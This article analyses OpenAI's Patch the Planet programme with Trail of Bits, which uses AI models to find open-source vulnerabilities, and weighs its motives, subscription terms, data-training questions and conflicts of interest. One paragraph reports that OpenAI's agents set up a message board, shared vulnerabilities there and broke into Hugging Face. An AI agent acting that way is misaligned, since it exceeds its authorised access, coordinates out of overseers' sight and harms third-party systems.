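OpenAI wrote in its launch post that AI is accelerating the discovery of vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits was more direct and named GPT-5.5-Cyber among the models producing the "firehose" of findings. Guido told WIRED that the programme was an effort to get open-source software "ahead of AI bug-hunting tools". Techzine explained that the aim is for as many projects as possible to fix their easiest bugs in case a company later makes a model like Mythos generally available.

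This motive is well documented and consistent with the work. Guido's engineers looked first for severe bugs that were easy to discover, because an attacker with a new model would probably find those first.

Critics can reply that OpenAI is offering a small remedy for a danger it helps to create, and they can point to a real incident. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was still investigating how its own tools had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Two OpenAI employees said the company's agents had set up a message board and shared vulnerabilities there, which eventually helped them break in.

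OpenAI could argue that other companies' models would find the same bugs even if it stopped. This is partly true, since Claude found the zlib flaw. But the argument is a better reason to pay for repairs than an excuse for adding to the danger. A company can also sincerely want to reduce a harm while still profiting from the technology that causes it.

### Does the free access create dependence?

Participants get six months of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI introduced that subscription in December 2024 at $200 a month, so at that price the offer is worth $1,200, much less than a week of a security engineer's time. Neither company says in its programme announcement what happens afterwards. For projects that received access at the launch, the six months end in late December 2026, so nobody yet knows how many will pay to continue.

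The offer also predates Patch the Planet. The Decoder's *OpenAI offers open-source maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro* describes nearly the same package, which OpenAI began offering to maintainers in March. OpenAI therefore did not design the subscription as a hook for the programme, though it may have designed the earlier offer to attract long-term users.

In its description of the March offer, OpenAI says developers should use the coding tools they prefer, including ones made by others. This is some evidence against a plan to lock them in. But on the same page it offers API credits to projects that use Codex to review pull requests or automate maintenance, and Codex is harder to give up for those tasks than for occasional help with a patch.

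Some maintainers thought OpenAI was offering too little. One commenter on Hacker News said six months was not enough from a company that had already "ripped off" the world's open-source code, but preferred the offer to Anthropic's because OpenAI did not require participants to take part in its marketing.

OpenAI's terms for the March offer let the company alone decide which benefits an approved applicant receives. Under those terms, the ChatGPT Pro benefit lasts for a limited time, and OpenAI's ordinary terms of use still apply. Neither programme announcement says whether the March terms also apply to Patch the Planet.

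### What OpenAI may do with project data

Trail of Bits' *Privacy Policy* says that the firm shares applicants' submissions with OpenAI so that the two companies can review applications together. OpenAI therefore has a say in which projects get help.

The launch posts neither claim nor rule out a right to train on participants' data. Whether OpenAI can do so may depend on which of its services a person uses. OpenAI's 2025 business terms, quoted in a blog post by ice-ice-bear (2026), bar it from using customers' content to improve its services unless they explicitly agree. But ChatGPT Pro is a plan for individuals, whose conversations OpenAI has generally used for training unless they opted out.

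Open-source code is already public, so OpenAI does not need the programme to obtain it. The more sensitive material is unpublished, such as a proof of concept under embargo or a maintainer's explanation of why a convincing report is wrong. Thousands of such explanations could help train a model to recognise false positives, so a maintainer has reason to check the free subscription's data settings before using it for private reports. The companies could settle whether OpenAI can train on this material by publishing the terms that cover Trail of Bits' own use of the models, since its engineers handle most of the secret findings.

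### Trail of Bits as partner and source

OpenAI pays Trail of Bits, which is also the main source on the programme's results. Trail of Bits runs the tracker, writes the field reports and chooses which maintainers' comments to publish. It could lose OpenAI's support if the results are poor.

Trail of Bits' broader argument also suits its business. The firm wrote at the launch that the advantage is "no longer in finding bugs, but everything after", meaning the checking, patching and hardening that it sells to clients. The argument may still be right, since maintainers of PHP and Netty, who do not work for the firm, have also described a shortage of people to handle reports and repairs.

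Risky Bulletin's interview with Guido is the clearest case of paid coverage. The podcast labels it as sponsored by Trail of Bits. It is a reasonable source for what Guido says his engineers do, but not for how well they do it. HackerOne's launch article is also an announcement by a partner, one that sells help with handling vulnerability reports.

Trail of Bits has published some unflattering details, including searches that found nothing and prompts that produced useless reports. Outsiders can confirm some of its successes. The release notes for zlib credit the firm with eight findings, and aiohttp's maintainers published their own account of the bugs it reported. The conflict of interest matters most for claims that only Trail of Bits can check, such as how much time the models saved or how many findings its engineers rejected.

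### Coverage after the PHP flaws

In June reporters mostly asked why OpenAI had started the programme and whether it would last, but in October they focused on the flaws, the leak and the rush to install updates. Krazit wrote that the discovery was in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies, but that the process broke down "at the moment of truth". Zorz focused on OpenAI's plan for the next such case and did not discuss the company's rivalry with Anthropic.

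The episode gave OpenAI a much stronger success story than a count of pull requests. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* attributed the claim to the company and contrasted two weeks of AI-assisted work with a bug that had "stumped human developers". Krazit credited the programme with finding both flaws, although OpenAI credits Calif with only one. OpenAI filed its post about the response under both "Product" and "Security", but had filed the June announcement under "Security" alone.

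This coverage is better evidence of the programme's usefulness than of OpenAI's motives, because OpenAI would have wanted to find the PHP flaws and help fix them whether it was seeking publicity or trying to prevent attacks.

### Whether the motive affects the fixes

The fix to aiohttp's cookie handling protects a user's login regardless of why OpenAI paid for the bug search. Maintainers can read, test and reject the patch without having to trust the company.

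Motives can still influence which software gets attention. Helping Python and cURL brings better publicity than helping an obscure library with one maintainer, even if many products depend on that library. Python and cURL are also sensible choices for protecting as many people as possible, so readers cannot tell from the list of participants which consideration mattered more. A list of rejected applicants, with reasons, would be more informative, but the companies have not published one.
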